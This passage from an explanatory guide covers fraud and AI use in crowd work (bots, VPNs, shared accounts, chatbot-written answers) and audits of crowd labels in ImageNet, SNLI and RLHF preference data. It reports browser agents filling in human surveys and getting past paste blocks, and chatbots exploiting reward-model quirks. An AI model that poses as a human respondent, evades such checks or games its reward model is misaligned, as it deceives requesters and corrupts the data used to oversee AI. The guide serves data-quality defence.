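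The best results came from combining this measure with the software's own uncertainty about each item. With labels that were right 60% of the time, the software's average accuracy across the datasets was 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when every item got the same number of extra labels. For these results, Sheng and colleagues assumed that mistakes are random and that every item is equally hard, but they warned that real workers' errors would probably be correlated. If so, a program that keeps buying labels for a misleading item would only confirm the wrong answer.

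## Detecting bots, shared accounts and answers written by AI

Voting rules assume that each answer comes from a different person. In the summer of 2018, researchers running surveys on Mechanical Turk noticed that dozens of supposedly unrelated accounts were behaving like one person. From 2023, they also had to ask how many workers were passing the questions to a chatbot.

### Sixty-eight accounts in Buffalo

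The first warning sign was that many answers came from exactly the same map coordinates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Researchers Investigate Problems With MTurk Data*. Ryan (2018), in *Data contamination on MTurk*, found this pattern in a political advertising experiment with 1,097 responses. Sixty-eight came from one spot in Buffalo, New York, each from a different account. Of those 68, 47 gave their age as 30. All but one of these 47 said they were men, and about two-thirds left the comment "good".

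One of these accounts wrote that the candidate in a campaign video had resigned from his job. He resigned only in the other version of the video, which this account had not received, so whoever was answering had seen both. Other accounts submitted identical sentences about breakfast at the same moment, which suggests software. But somebody had clearly watched the video, so Ryan concluded that a person was using a program to help answer.

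Deleting every response from a repeated location would have missed 20 similar responses that Ryan found from other places, and it would have removed many honest people who shared coordinates with someone else by chance. By Ryan's count, at least 9% of the responses were fraudulent, and there was no obvious way to remove them all and keep the honest ones.

### Workers who hid their location

Two years later, *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Ryan, 2020) summarized more systematic work by two research teams. Much of the fraud came from people outside the United States who used a virtual private network (VPN) to take surveys reserved for Americans. A VPN passes internet traffic through another computer, so a website receives that computer's address instead of the worker's. Most of these people clicked through surveys as fast as they could, which shrank the effects measured in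 experiments by perhaps 10% to 30%. For example, if a fifth of participants answer at random, a true difference of 10 points between two groups shrinks to 8.

Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2018), in *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research*, linked part of the fraud to hardship abroad. The same team checked 24,610 responses to surveys they had run since 2013, all of which asked for Americans with an approval rate of at least 95%. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of responses came from abroad or from addresses that hid the worker's location. The share had already passed 15% in April 2015, years before the fraud caused alarm.

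The team found little sign of bots, meaning programs that answer without a person. In one survey, 576 people finished and only six others stopped at a test designed to block such programs. Simple checks, such as whether a worker's age matched their year of birth, caught 3% of workers with ordinary American internet addresses and 24% of those who hid their location. People did much of the clicking in 2018, some with help from software and some with several accounts, so "bots" is mostly the wrong word for what happened.

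To fix this, the team looked up each worker's IP address on arrival and turned away anyone whose address was foreign or hidden. Since some Americans use a VPN for privacy, the survey first asked people to switch theirs off. In a trial, this blocked 85 of 406 people, and only one complained.

Location may not matter for the shop's pairs of listings, since someone in Caracas can compare two phones as well as someone in Buffalo. The risk to the shop is that one person will judge the same pair from several accounts.

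### How much of the data was usable

Chmielewski and Kucker (2020), in *An MTurk Crisis?*, used data from before, during and after the summer of 2018 to measure the change. More participants failed checks on their answers, a widely used personality questionnaire became less reliable, and some well-established findings no longer appeared. Screening the data reduced these problems.

The most quoted figure is much worse, with the psychologists Webb and Tangney reporting in 2022 that only 14 of their 529 participants, or 2.6%, had given valid answers. *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* (Cuskley and Sulik, 2024) goes through the steps by which the other 515 dropped out.

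| Reason for exclusion | People |
|---|---|
| Not eligible for the study | 193 |
| Failed a quiz on the consent form | 136 |
| Did not complete the survey | 60 |
| Failed attention checks | 16 |
| Response time | 47 |
| Unusual written answers | 77 |

(These figures add up to all 529, which would leave nobody. The last one is probably the number who reached that step, of whom 63 failed.)

The 329 people in the first two rows never took the survey, so they are little evidence of the quality of its answers. Of the 140 who completed it, 14 is 10%. That is still very low, but the survey could take 50 minutes, paid about $6, and asked for at least 20 sentences of writing at the end. Webb and Tangney treated answers as suspicious when several people wrote that they would get married or buy a car, though many people in their early twenties expect to do these things. *Too Anecdotal to Be True?*,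 another reply to the study, also blames choices in the study's design. Cuskley and Sulik cite an estimate that about 60% of unfiltered workers gave acceptable data, which is a better guide to Mechanical Turk at that time than 2.6%.

### Comparing platforms

Much of the early evidence that other platforms were better than Mechanical Turk came from people with an interest in the result. Peer and colleagues, who included the chief executive of Prolific, ranked Prolific first. CloudResearch objected that Peer's team had switched off many of its quality filters, and the team added a second study with the filters on. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), who worked for none of the companies, give this history as a reason for their own comparison in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*.

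Researchers gave the same survey to about 500 people on each of several platforms, then divided what they had paid by the number of people who gave good answers. A good respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 through CloudResearch, $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $8.17 on Qualtrics, which recruits from market-research panels. Workers on the first three all received 96 cents. Mechanical Turk's 20% fee brought the cost of each participant to $1.15, which implies that only about 26% were good. Prolific's 30% fee made each participant slightly more expensive, at about $1.25, but the same calculation implies that about 66% were good.

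*Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk* describes a test with 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should tend to disagree with the other, and on Prolific and CloudResearch's newer platform, Connect, they mostly did. On Mechanical Turk, people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite in over 96% of the pairs. Neither common attention checks nor admitting only workers with good reputations fixed the problem.

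Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, suggest that reputations failed because universities usually expect researchers to pay everyone who finishes a study, so an account that gives useless answers can keep a low rejection rate. They also note that an earlier comparison found no difference between Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and that Prolific's mix of participants became skewed in 2021 after a blogger recommended it to an audience of mostly young women. A platform's ranking therefore applies only to the year of the study.

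### Summaries that workers did not write

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by the following June Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West were testing how many Mechanical Turk workers used it (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They paid workers $1 to condense a medical paper's abstract from about 400 words to about 100, which is laborious for a person but easy for a chatbot. Researchers had also run the task before ChatGPT existed, so the earlier summaries were certainly written by people.

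The team trained a program to distinguish those older summaries from ones they generated with ChatGPT. It was right on 99% of examples it had not seen. They then ran it on 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It rated 21 of them (46%) as more likely than not to come from an LLM, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely. The often-quoted range of 33% to 46% reflects only the choice between these two cut-offs. With just 46 summaries, sampling uncertainty alone widens the lower estimate to between 20% and 45%, and the higher one to between 31% and 61%.

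The page also recorded when workers pasted text. Five workers typed everything, and the program classed all five summaries as human. Among 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it classed 10 as synthetic. This supports the estimate but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows what the workers did. The 99% figure applies to ChatGPT's answers to the researchers' own request, but workers may have used other models or edited what they got. Nobody had told the workers not to use a chatbot, so those who did were not necessarily cheating.

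### The same survey on two platforms

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) studied an ordinary survey instead of a task made for chatbots. In July and August 2025, they asked 250 Americans, all with approval rates above 98%, what data drones should be allowed to collect. The survey had both multiple-choice and written questions, and the five-minute version paid $1.25 on both platforms.

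| Platform | Version | People | Suspected of using an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Five minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | Ten minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | Five minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | Five minutes, with copying and pasting blocked | 51 | At least 27.5%, by a different method |

In the first four groups, Xu and Malkin suspected anyone who met at least one of these conditions:

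- The person copied text from the survey and also pasted in text from elsewhere, each time at least ten words.
- The person pasted at least once for every written question. This catches people who show a chatbot a picture of the page and so have nothing to copy.
- The person admitted to using AI, after a promise that the answer would not affect their pay.

The copying rule can flag an honest person who looks up a phrase from the survey and drafts the answers in another program. It can also miss someone who retypes a chatbot's answer, or who sends it pictures and pastes only once or twice. Nor can it distinguish a worker who had a chatbot write everything from one who had it correct the grammar. Admissions can be wrong too, since a worker who clicks at random may "admit" to something they didn't do, but they barely affect the result. On Mechanical Turk, the copying rule flagged 39 of the 49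 by itself, and it caught 17 of the 19 people who admitted using AI.

Because the samples are small, the figure for Mechanical Turk could be anywhere from about 70% to 92% allowing for chance, and the one for Prolific from about 3% to 19%. These ranges are far apart, so chance doesn't explain the gap between the platforms.

Twenty of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants (40.8%) shared the first three of the four parts of their internet address with another participant, while nobody on Prolific did. A household, an office or a VPN can produce such matches, but so can one person with many accounts. The 83.7% is a share of accounts, so it may differ considerably from the share of people.

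Some familiar signals were weak. Suspected LLM users were not faster than the others; their median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. Frequent switching to another browser tab classified 79.9% of people correctly, but only 46 of the 199 people were suspects, so labelling nobody a suspect would have agreed with the copying rule 77% of the time.

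Odd questions that needed a written answer worked better. When Xu and Malkin asked whom people would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspects chose a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153. Suspects also did worse on a multiple-choice question that checked whether they had understood the survey (67% right, against 91%), although the current chatbots all answered it correctly. Perhaps the suspects used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves.

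### What asking and blocking achieve

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the summarising task from Veselovsky's first study, this time on Prolific, with 720 people randomly assigned to nine versions. With no precautions, estimated LLM use was 27.6%. Directly asking people not to use LLMs and blocking pasting together reduced it to 15.8%. Only asking people to use their own words had almost no effect. Asking people afterwards whether they had used an LLM was unreliable. Of 31 people who had left strong evidence of it, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

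Blocking was much less useful in Xu and Malkin's study on Mechanical Turk. Suspected LLM use fell from 83.7% to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of responses were now worthless, such as "yes" or "no" to a question that needed a sentence, or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. The fall is also uncertain. The copying rule had provided the best evidence of LLM use, but it can't work when nobody can paste, so the researchers had to judge these responses by hand. In 13.7% of cases there was no record of typing, which suggests that those workers had disabled the code on the page.

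Browser agents, which fill in web pages for a person, may make copying and pasting obsolete. Xu and Malkin saw no sign of them among their participants, so in February 2026 they ran 270 tests themselves. Google's Gemini agent refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed the normal survey in 17 of 30 attempts and got past the block on pasting in 18 of 30, but it refused all 30 times when the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 surveys with the same request. When the agents finished, they nearly always declared that AI had filled in the form. Asking for answers without AI is therefore worthwhile, although a determined worker can instruct an agent to lie, and these products have changed since the tests.

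### Why one model behind five workers spoils a vote

Workers who use a chatbot don't always give worse answers. In the Prolific experiment, the summaries that looked synthetic kept 40% of the original's important words, compared with 31% for the human ones. But the synthetic-looking summaries were much more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27% for the human summaries. Xu and Malkin found the same thing in the answers to their survey.

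This similarity undermines voting, which relies on workers making different mistakes. If four of the five workers on a pair paste the two listings into the same model and it overlooks the storage size, all four votes will be wrong. The shop has paid for five opinions but received only two independent ones. The vote also won't be close, so the pair won't go to an employee as it should. ("Combining several workers' answers" calculates the effect of shared mistakes on accuracy.)

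None of these studies measured LLM use on two-button questions. Workers are probably less tempted to use an LLM for these, since pressing a button is less work than consulting a chatbot, though an AI agent would remove that difference. LLM use is also harder to detect on these questions because the worker has no text to paste.

The shop can instead look for a model's mistakes in the workers' answers. It asks a few popular models to judge its gold pairs and sets aside ten that they get wrong but careful people usually get right. A worker who is right 90% of the time will miss five or more of these ten about once in 600 cases. Someone who relays answers from one of these models will miss all ten. A person who guesses will miss about half, but will also fail the ordinary gold pairs. Pairs that models get wrong become harder to find as the models improve.

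### What to record and how to read it

Requesters know about the problem but have no settled way of handling it. Of the 155 researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues, 100 had collected written answers from crowds, and 44 of those had noticed LLM use. (Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in the survey.) The two signs researchers relied on most were AI-sounding style and unusually fast work. Xu and Malkin's timings suggest that speed is a better sign of carelessness than of chatbot use. Standard checks also offer little protection. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Westwood, which found that LLM answers can pass them.

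For each answer, the shop should record the worker's ID, the IP address, when the question appeared and when the answer arrived. It should also record any copying or pasting, with the length of the text, and whether the worker typed anything. It needs to tell workers about the recording in advance and limit it to its own page. No single signal proves that an answer came from a bot, a shared account or an AI, because each signal has an innocent explanation.

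| Signal | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several accounts with the same or neighbouring addresses | One person with several accounts | A family, an office or a shared VPN |
| An address that belongs to a VPN | A worker hiding their location | A wish for privacy |
| Identical sentences arriving at the same moment | Software filling in several forms | Short answers that many people would give |
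| Question copied out, long text pasted in | A chatbot wrote the answer | The worker drafted it in another program |
| A long answer with no typing or pasting | A browser agent or altered page | Dictation software |
| Answers faster than anyone could read | Clicking without looking | A fault in the timer |
| The same mistakes as a popular model | The worker relays its answers | The pair misleads people too |

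A flag is more reliable when the behaviour it detects is common. Suppose a rule catches 90% of LLM users and wrongly flags 5% of honest workers. If 8% of 1,000 workers use an LLM, the rule flags 72 of them and 46 honest workers, so 39% of its flags are wrong. If 80% use one, it flags 720 of them and only 10 honest workers. A rule that worked well on Mechanical Turk in 2025 could therefore flag many honest workers on Prolific. Requiring a second, unrelated signal removes most of these false alarms but also misses some real cases.

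### What to do with a flagged answer

Of the 44 researchers who had noticed LLM use, 57% excluded the answers, 39% rejected the work and 39% blocked the worker, with some doing more than one of these. Another 14% kept the answers in their data without special treatment. Researchers need much less evidence to exclude an answer than to refuse to pay for it.

1. Leave the flagged answer out of the vote and buy a replacement from another worker. If several accounts seem to belong to one person, keep at most one of their answers to each pair.
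2. Look at the worker's other answers and gold questions. One pasted reply means little, but the same pattern in 50 of them is hard to explain away.
3. Ask the worker what happened before deciding anything else. A shared address may turn out to be a married couple.
4. Pay for the work, and stop offering tasks to that worker if the doubts remain. Reject only where the evidence would convince a stranger, such as text that has nothing to do with the question.

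The shop should write these rules down before it sees the results, so that it isn't tempted to throw out workers just for disagreeing with the majority. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the workers they suspected.

Paying a worker under suspicion costs the requester little. For 100 pairs judged at 10 cents each, the requester pays $12, including a 20% fee. If it rejects all 100 as separate assignments and the worker was honest, the worker loses $10 and perhaps access to other work, because the rejections lower their approval rate.

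## Auditing crowd labels used to train and test AI

Crowd workers labelled many of the datasets that developers have used to train and compare AI systems. An audit checks a finished set of labels against more careful judgements. Researchers have audited several famous datasets, and many of the errors they found came from the design of the question rather than from careless workers.

### How workers built ImageNet

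ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by what they show. Its creators wanted thousands of pictures for each of tens of thousands of nouns. Li and Deng recall in *Where have we been?* that they first planned to use undergraduates. With 10,000 candidate pictures in each of 40,000 categories, and three people checking each picture for half a second, the job would have taken one person about 19 years without a break. Instead, 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers from 167 countries checked the pictures between 2007 and 2010.

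The project's first paper, *ImageNet*, described 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. A yearly contest then used 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million images for training software and 50,000 "validation" images that researchers still use to compare systems. A neural network's victory in the 2012 contest helped start the modern boom in AI.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the ImageNet pictures were labelled. For each category, software searched the web in several languages for the category's name and related phrases, such as "whippet", "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". Workers then read a definition of the category and selected the search results that showed it. At least ten workers voted on each picture in an initial sample from each category. The software used these votes to calculate how much agreement the category's remaining pictures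 needed. For example, a picture might need five votes to be labelled "Burmese cat", but far fewer to be labelled "cat".

The organisers checked 1,500 of the contest's images and found five errors, or 0.3%, which suggests a true rate between about 0.1% and 0.8%, allowing for sampling error. Later audits of the validation images, which came from the same process, found rates between 6% and 20%.

### The trouble with a yes-or-no question

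In ImageNet, the search query used to find a picture determined its proposed label. Workers could only accept or reject that label, and they did not know what the other categories were. A worker asked only whether a picture shows a "passenger car" may well say yes to a school bus, although ImageNet has a separate category for school buses. It also has 24 breeds of terrier, which few people can tell apart.

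In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) repeated the yes-or-no question for 10,000 validation images, but asked it about several possible labels per image. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one. When other workers saw the likely labels side by side and each had to choose one for the main object, they chose far fewer different labels overall.

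Tsipras and colleagues found 2,156 images with objects from at least two categories. In 650 of them, most workers thought the official label did not describe the main object.

This probably explains why the organisers found so few errors. If they also asked only whether each picture contained the named object, their check missed the same kind of error as the original task, and a larger sample would not have helped.

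Software can learn which of several correct labels a dataset usually gives an image. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the validation images by showing workers up to eight possible labels at once and combining five workers' answers with Dawid and Skene's method (see "Combining several workers' answers"). Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also showed a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are also ImageNet categories. A system that named one of the visible objects at random would therefore match the official label about 30% of the time. Two leading systems matched it 71% of the time, so they had learned which label was usual for these pictures.

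### Rechecking ten test sets

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to choose which ones to check. A model estimated the probability of every possible label for each item, and the software flagged items where the official label had a low probability and another label had a much higher one. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged item alongside examples of both categories and chose the official label, the model's label, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the official label, the team counted it as an error. For the two largest datasets, they checked only a sample of the flagged items.

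| Dataset | What it contains | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photos, 10 categories | 0.54% |
| 20news | Online forum posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photos of objects | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photos, 1,000 categories | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photos, 100 categories | 5.85% |
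| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 10.12% |

The estimated label error rate averages 3.3%. Not all of these labels came from crowd workers; those in IMDB, for example, come from reviewers' star ratings. The estimates are minimums because nobody checked the items that the software did not flag.

Northcutt and colleagues checked how much they had missed by having experts review 1,934 ImageNet pictures, including 1,000 that the software had not flagged. The experts spent 67 seconds on each picture, compared with five seconds for the workers, and found a problem with 16% of the unflagged ones. Because unflagged pictures made up 89% of the total, this raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6% to about 20%.

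That 20% includes many pictures whose official label was correct but that also fitted another label. Weighting the experts' results for flagged and unflagged pictures gives about 9% with a wrong label and another 9% or 10% that fit two labels. A buyer who reads that a fifth of the labels are errors needs to know whether that figure includes pictures that fit two labels.

### What corrections did to the rankings

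Northcutt and colleagues also ranked 34 image-recognition systems before and after correcting the ImageNet labels. The ranking hardly changed across the whole test set, but it almost reversed on just the pictures whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large system, fell from 1st to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from 34th to 1st. The researchers suggest that larger systems are better at learning the patterns in wrong labels.

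This reversal is partly arithmetic. When a picture's official label is wrong, a system can match the old label or the corrected one, but not both, so systems that match more of the old labels have fewer chances to match the new ones. The corrected labels also came from a ResNet-50 model's suggestions, which favours systems that resemble it. The result is a reason to be careful with very noisy data, but it doesn't show that the published rankings were wrong.

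In the latest audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images using seven annotators they trained themselves. About 12% of the official labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that fitted no category. A third of the images needed more than one label. When predictions counted as correct if they matched any valid label, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02, a specialist image-recognition system, stayed at about 91%. The old labels had therefore exaggerated the gap between general-purpose and specialist models.

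Volkov and colleagues expected to write good guidelines once and follow them, but had to revise them throughout the project. At first, annotators labelled every object they could find, including socks and car wheels that took up a few dozen pixels, so the result depended on how hard each person looked. The team switched to labelling objects that stand out at first sight. They also added a tag for toys and drawings to handle questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun. Earlier audits had similar problems. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) compares several of them and puts pictures whose labels were corrected differently by different audits in a separate group.

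### When every label is right but the dataset is flawed

Checking items one at a time misses some faults. In the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), crowd workers read a sentence, called the premise, and wrote three new ones: one that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Developers used the sentences to train and test software that decides whether one sentence follows from another.

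In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple program to guess which of the three kinds a sentence was without seeing the premise. It was right 67% of the time, though without the premise it should have done no better than the 34% scored by always giving the most common answer. On a newer dataset, MultiNLI, it scored about 53%.

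The program had learned workers' writing habits, which researchers call *annotation artefacts*. To write a false sentence quickly, workers added "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For true sentences, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for "dog". For sentences that might be true, they added a reason or a detail.

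Workers may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions. The worked example began with two dogs running through a field. It gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence, and the sentence that might be true had puppies running "to catch a stick". "Outdoors" and "animal" both became strong clues that a sentence was true.

These clues made language software look better than it was. One leading system of the time scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test, but 72.7% on the items that the simple program got wrong. Removing the easy items doesn't fully solve the problem. For example, if a requester deletes every false sentence that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that a sentence isn't false.

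*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study that found clues of this kind in six out of ten such datasets. Replacing the workers with language models did not solve the problem. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the instructions SNLI's workers had received. Programs that never saw the premise guessed the right answer 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the workers' sentences. GPT-4 had used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its false sentences. Newer models may write more varied sentences, but a requester can run the same test on them by hiding the part of the question that should decide the answer and checking whether software can still guess it.

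### Rating stories

Researchers have also relied on crowd workers to judge how well AI systems write. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had workers and English teachers rate stories written by people and by a language model. Only the teachers' ratings distinguished the human stories from the machine's, even when the workers were strictly screened. The workers' ratings improved when they saw a human story and a machine story together.

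Language models write much better now than they did in 2021, so teachers would also find this comparison harder, but the problem with the ratings remains. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of twenty years of such evaluations, which found that researchers often didn't define the qualities they asked people to rate, or defined the same quality differently. Workers asked to rate "fluency" from 1 to 5 without a definition will make up their own.

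Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. Random errors make a measurement *unreliable*, so repeating it gives different results. Systematic errors make it *invalid*, because it consistently measures something other than what the researcher wanted. Adding workers can fix unreliable ratings but not invalid ones.

### How comparisons train a chatbot

Preference ratings are usually choices between two answers, since comparing is easier than scoring. AI developers use them to train a *reward model*, also called a preference model, which gives any answer a numerical score. If answer A's score is higher than B's by *d*, the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

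1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the scores differ by 1, and an 88% chance if they differ by 2. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. The developer then has a chatbot write many answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces the workers at this stage because they could not read so many answers.

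*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected crowd judgements to train an early chatbot. About 80% of the data came from Mechanical Turk and the rest from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Workers chatted with a model and received two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. The main dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, and the team added more later.

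Anthropic mostly left workers to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It admitted American workers with Mechanical Turk's Masters label, then looked closely at roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. It chose which of them to keep based on how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, and did not test whether they chose the better answers. When the researchers later judged about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time. They called this poor, although they suspected the sample was unusually difficult.

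### Correcting agreement for chance

An agreement of 63% is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who choose at random between two answers agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If each answer is equally likely to be the better one, Anthropic's figure of 0.63 gives (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.26.

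The correction matters most when one answer is rare. Suppose two of the shop's employees each judge the same 100 pairs of listings.

| | Second says "same" | Second says "different" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First says "same"** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **First says "different"** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Two workers label 100 pairs as "same" or "different" and agree on 90. Each says "same" 10% of the time, so by chance alone both would say "same" on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of pairs and "different" on 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The workers agree so often mainly because most pairs are obviously different. They agree on only five of the 15 pairs that at least one of them calls the same.

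If the two people had each said "same" half the time, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. A requester should therefore report the table as well as kappa. Related statistics, such as Krippendorff's alpha, allow for more than two people and missing answers. Like plain agreement, kappa can't reveal mistakes that people share.

### What weak agreement does to training

Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed on about 63% of comparisons, but the workers' error rate need not be 37%, because the researchers could be wrong too. If every comparison had a right answer, and both groups found it 75% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, they would be both right or both wrong on 0.75² + 0.25², or about 63%, of comparisons.

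Random mistakes weaken the signal without reversing it. Suppose answer A is better than answer B. If 90% of workers choose A, the reward model learns a difference of about 2.2 between their scores. If only 63% do, the difference shrinks to about 0.5. A still scores higher, but the chatbot gets less extra reward for choosing it, and the developer needs more comparisons to be sure which answer is better. This helps explain why Anthropic's data was still useful. The resulting reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' choices did, perhaps because some of the workers' random mistakes had cancelled out.

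Mistakes that many workers share are worse, because the reward model learns them as if they were preferences. Bai and colleagues found that workers often preferred answers with links that did not work, although the instructions said that lying isn't helpful. The reward model showed a similar weakness in one test, where it scored a polished explanation of American elections that gave the wrong number of electors much higher than an admission of not knowing. A chatbot trained on such scores learns to sound well informed, whether or not it is right.

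Bai and colleagues also tested how far a chatbot could exploit a reward model's quirks. They trained one reward model on each half of their data, then used only one of the two to train a chatbot. After about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used in training rated the chatbot's answers higher than the other one did, so some of the apparent progress came from quirks in one half of the data. But this test can't detect a bias that most workers share, since both halves contain it.

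Soprano's *In Crowd Veritas* (2023) found that non-expert workers often agreed with experts about whether statements were true, but that cognitive biases could distort the workers' judgements. Trained annotators also make mistakes. When an OpenAI model disagreed with Volkov and colleagues' annotators on difficult images, the annotators accepted the model's suggestion about half the time.

By the end of 2022, Anthropic was already moving away from workers for part of the job. *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept their comparisons for helpfulness but used an AI model to judge harmlessness. ("Choosing between crowd workers, experts and AI models" discusses AI raters.)

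### Is disagreement noise or information?

Researchers disagree about what to do when workers give different answers to the same item. Some think a dataset should have a single correct answer for each item, and that disagreement is noise to remove through voting, better instructions or better workers. Others think people differ in their values, knowledge and background, so removing disagreement hides real differences and records the majority's opinion as fact.

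ImageNet supports the first view more than it might seem to. Volkov and colleagues' annotators disagreed about which tiny objects to label until they got a rule, so their disagreement came from a gap in the instructions. But a rule can also produce agreement simply by imposing an answer. All seven annotators were from Europe, and the team acknowledges that this may affect how the annotators interpreted some categories, such as the abaya, a robe that many Muslim women wear.

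The case for keeping disagreement is strongest for preferences. If 60% of workers prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, and the developer keeps every vote, the reward model learns to score A about 0.4 higher than B. If the developer records only that A won, training widens that gap as far as it can, as if everyone preferred A. But keeping every vote doesn't fully protect the minority. If 60% of people want short answers and 40% want long ones, short answers still score higher, so a chatbot trained to maximise its score will write them for everyone. To serve both groups, the developer has to record who preferred what.

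Asking the same workers the same questions again a few weeks later helps to distinguish random error from consistent disagreement. If workers contradict their own earlier answers almost as often as they contradict each other, most of the disagreement is noise. If they repeat their own answers but still differ from each other, they either hold different opinions or understood the question differently. Asking a few of them for their reasons will usually show which. A requester should correct misunderstandings but keep differences of opinion. This comparison is possible only if the requester has kept each worker's answers.

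### How to audit a finished set of labels

Suppose the shop has its 10,000 final labels, of which 500 say "same product" and 9,500 say "different products".

1. **Define an error.** Before looking at the labels, the shop decides how to count doubtful cases, such as a listing that leaves out the storage size. It should allow for "can't tell" as an answer, so that the audit doesn't repeat a flaw in the original question.
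2. **Check the costly labels in full.** A wrong "same product" deletes a real page, and at a minute each, one employee can check all 500 in a little over eight hours.
3. **Draw a random sample of the rest.** Software can flag suspicious labels for correction, but they can't serve as the sample, because the unflagged labels contain errors too. To estimate an error rate of around 5% to within 2 percentage points either way, the shop needs about 460 labels. Halving that margin takes four times as many. The size of the whole dataset hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.
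4. **Have two experts judge each pair separately.** They should not see the workers' answer, which could influence them. They then discuss the pairs on which they differ. Northcutt and colleagues' experts agreed on only 77% of images before discussing the rest. If the shop's experts still can't agree on a pair, it should count that pair separately.
5. **Calculate the error rate and its interval.** If the experts find 10 wrong labels in a sample of 500, the estimate is 2%. The 95% interval, calculated with Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula when errors are rare, runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. The shop has therefore probably missed between 100 and 350 duplicates. If the experts find no errors at all, the rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.
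6. **Sort the errors by cause.** If they are scattered, buying more answers per pair may help. If most involve phones with different storage sizes, the shop should correct the form and ask again about every pair of that kind.

If two experts each spend a minute on each of 500 pairs, they take about 17 hours in total, which costs $667 at $40 an hour. The interval accounts only for chance in which pairs were sampled. If the experts are wrong about 2% of pairs, the shop can't tell a label error rate of 2% from zero.

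For preference ratings that depend on taste, the requester can instead report how often workers agree with each other, how often they repeat their own choices, how many people supplied most of the data, and who they were.

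## Choosing between crowd workers, experts and AI models

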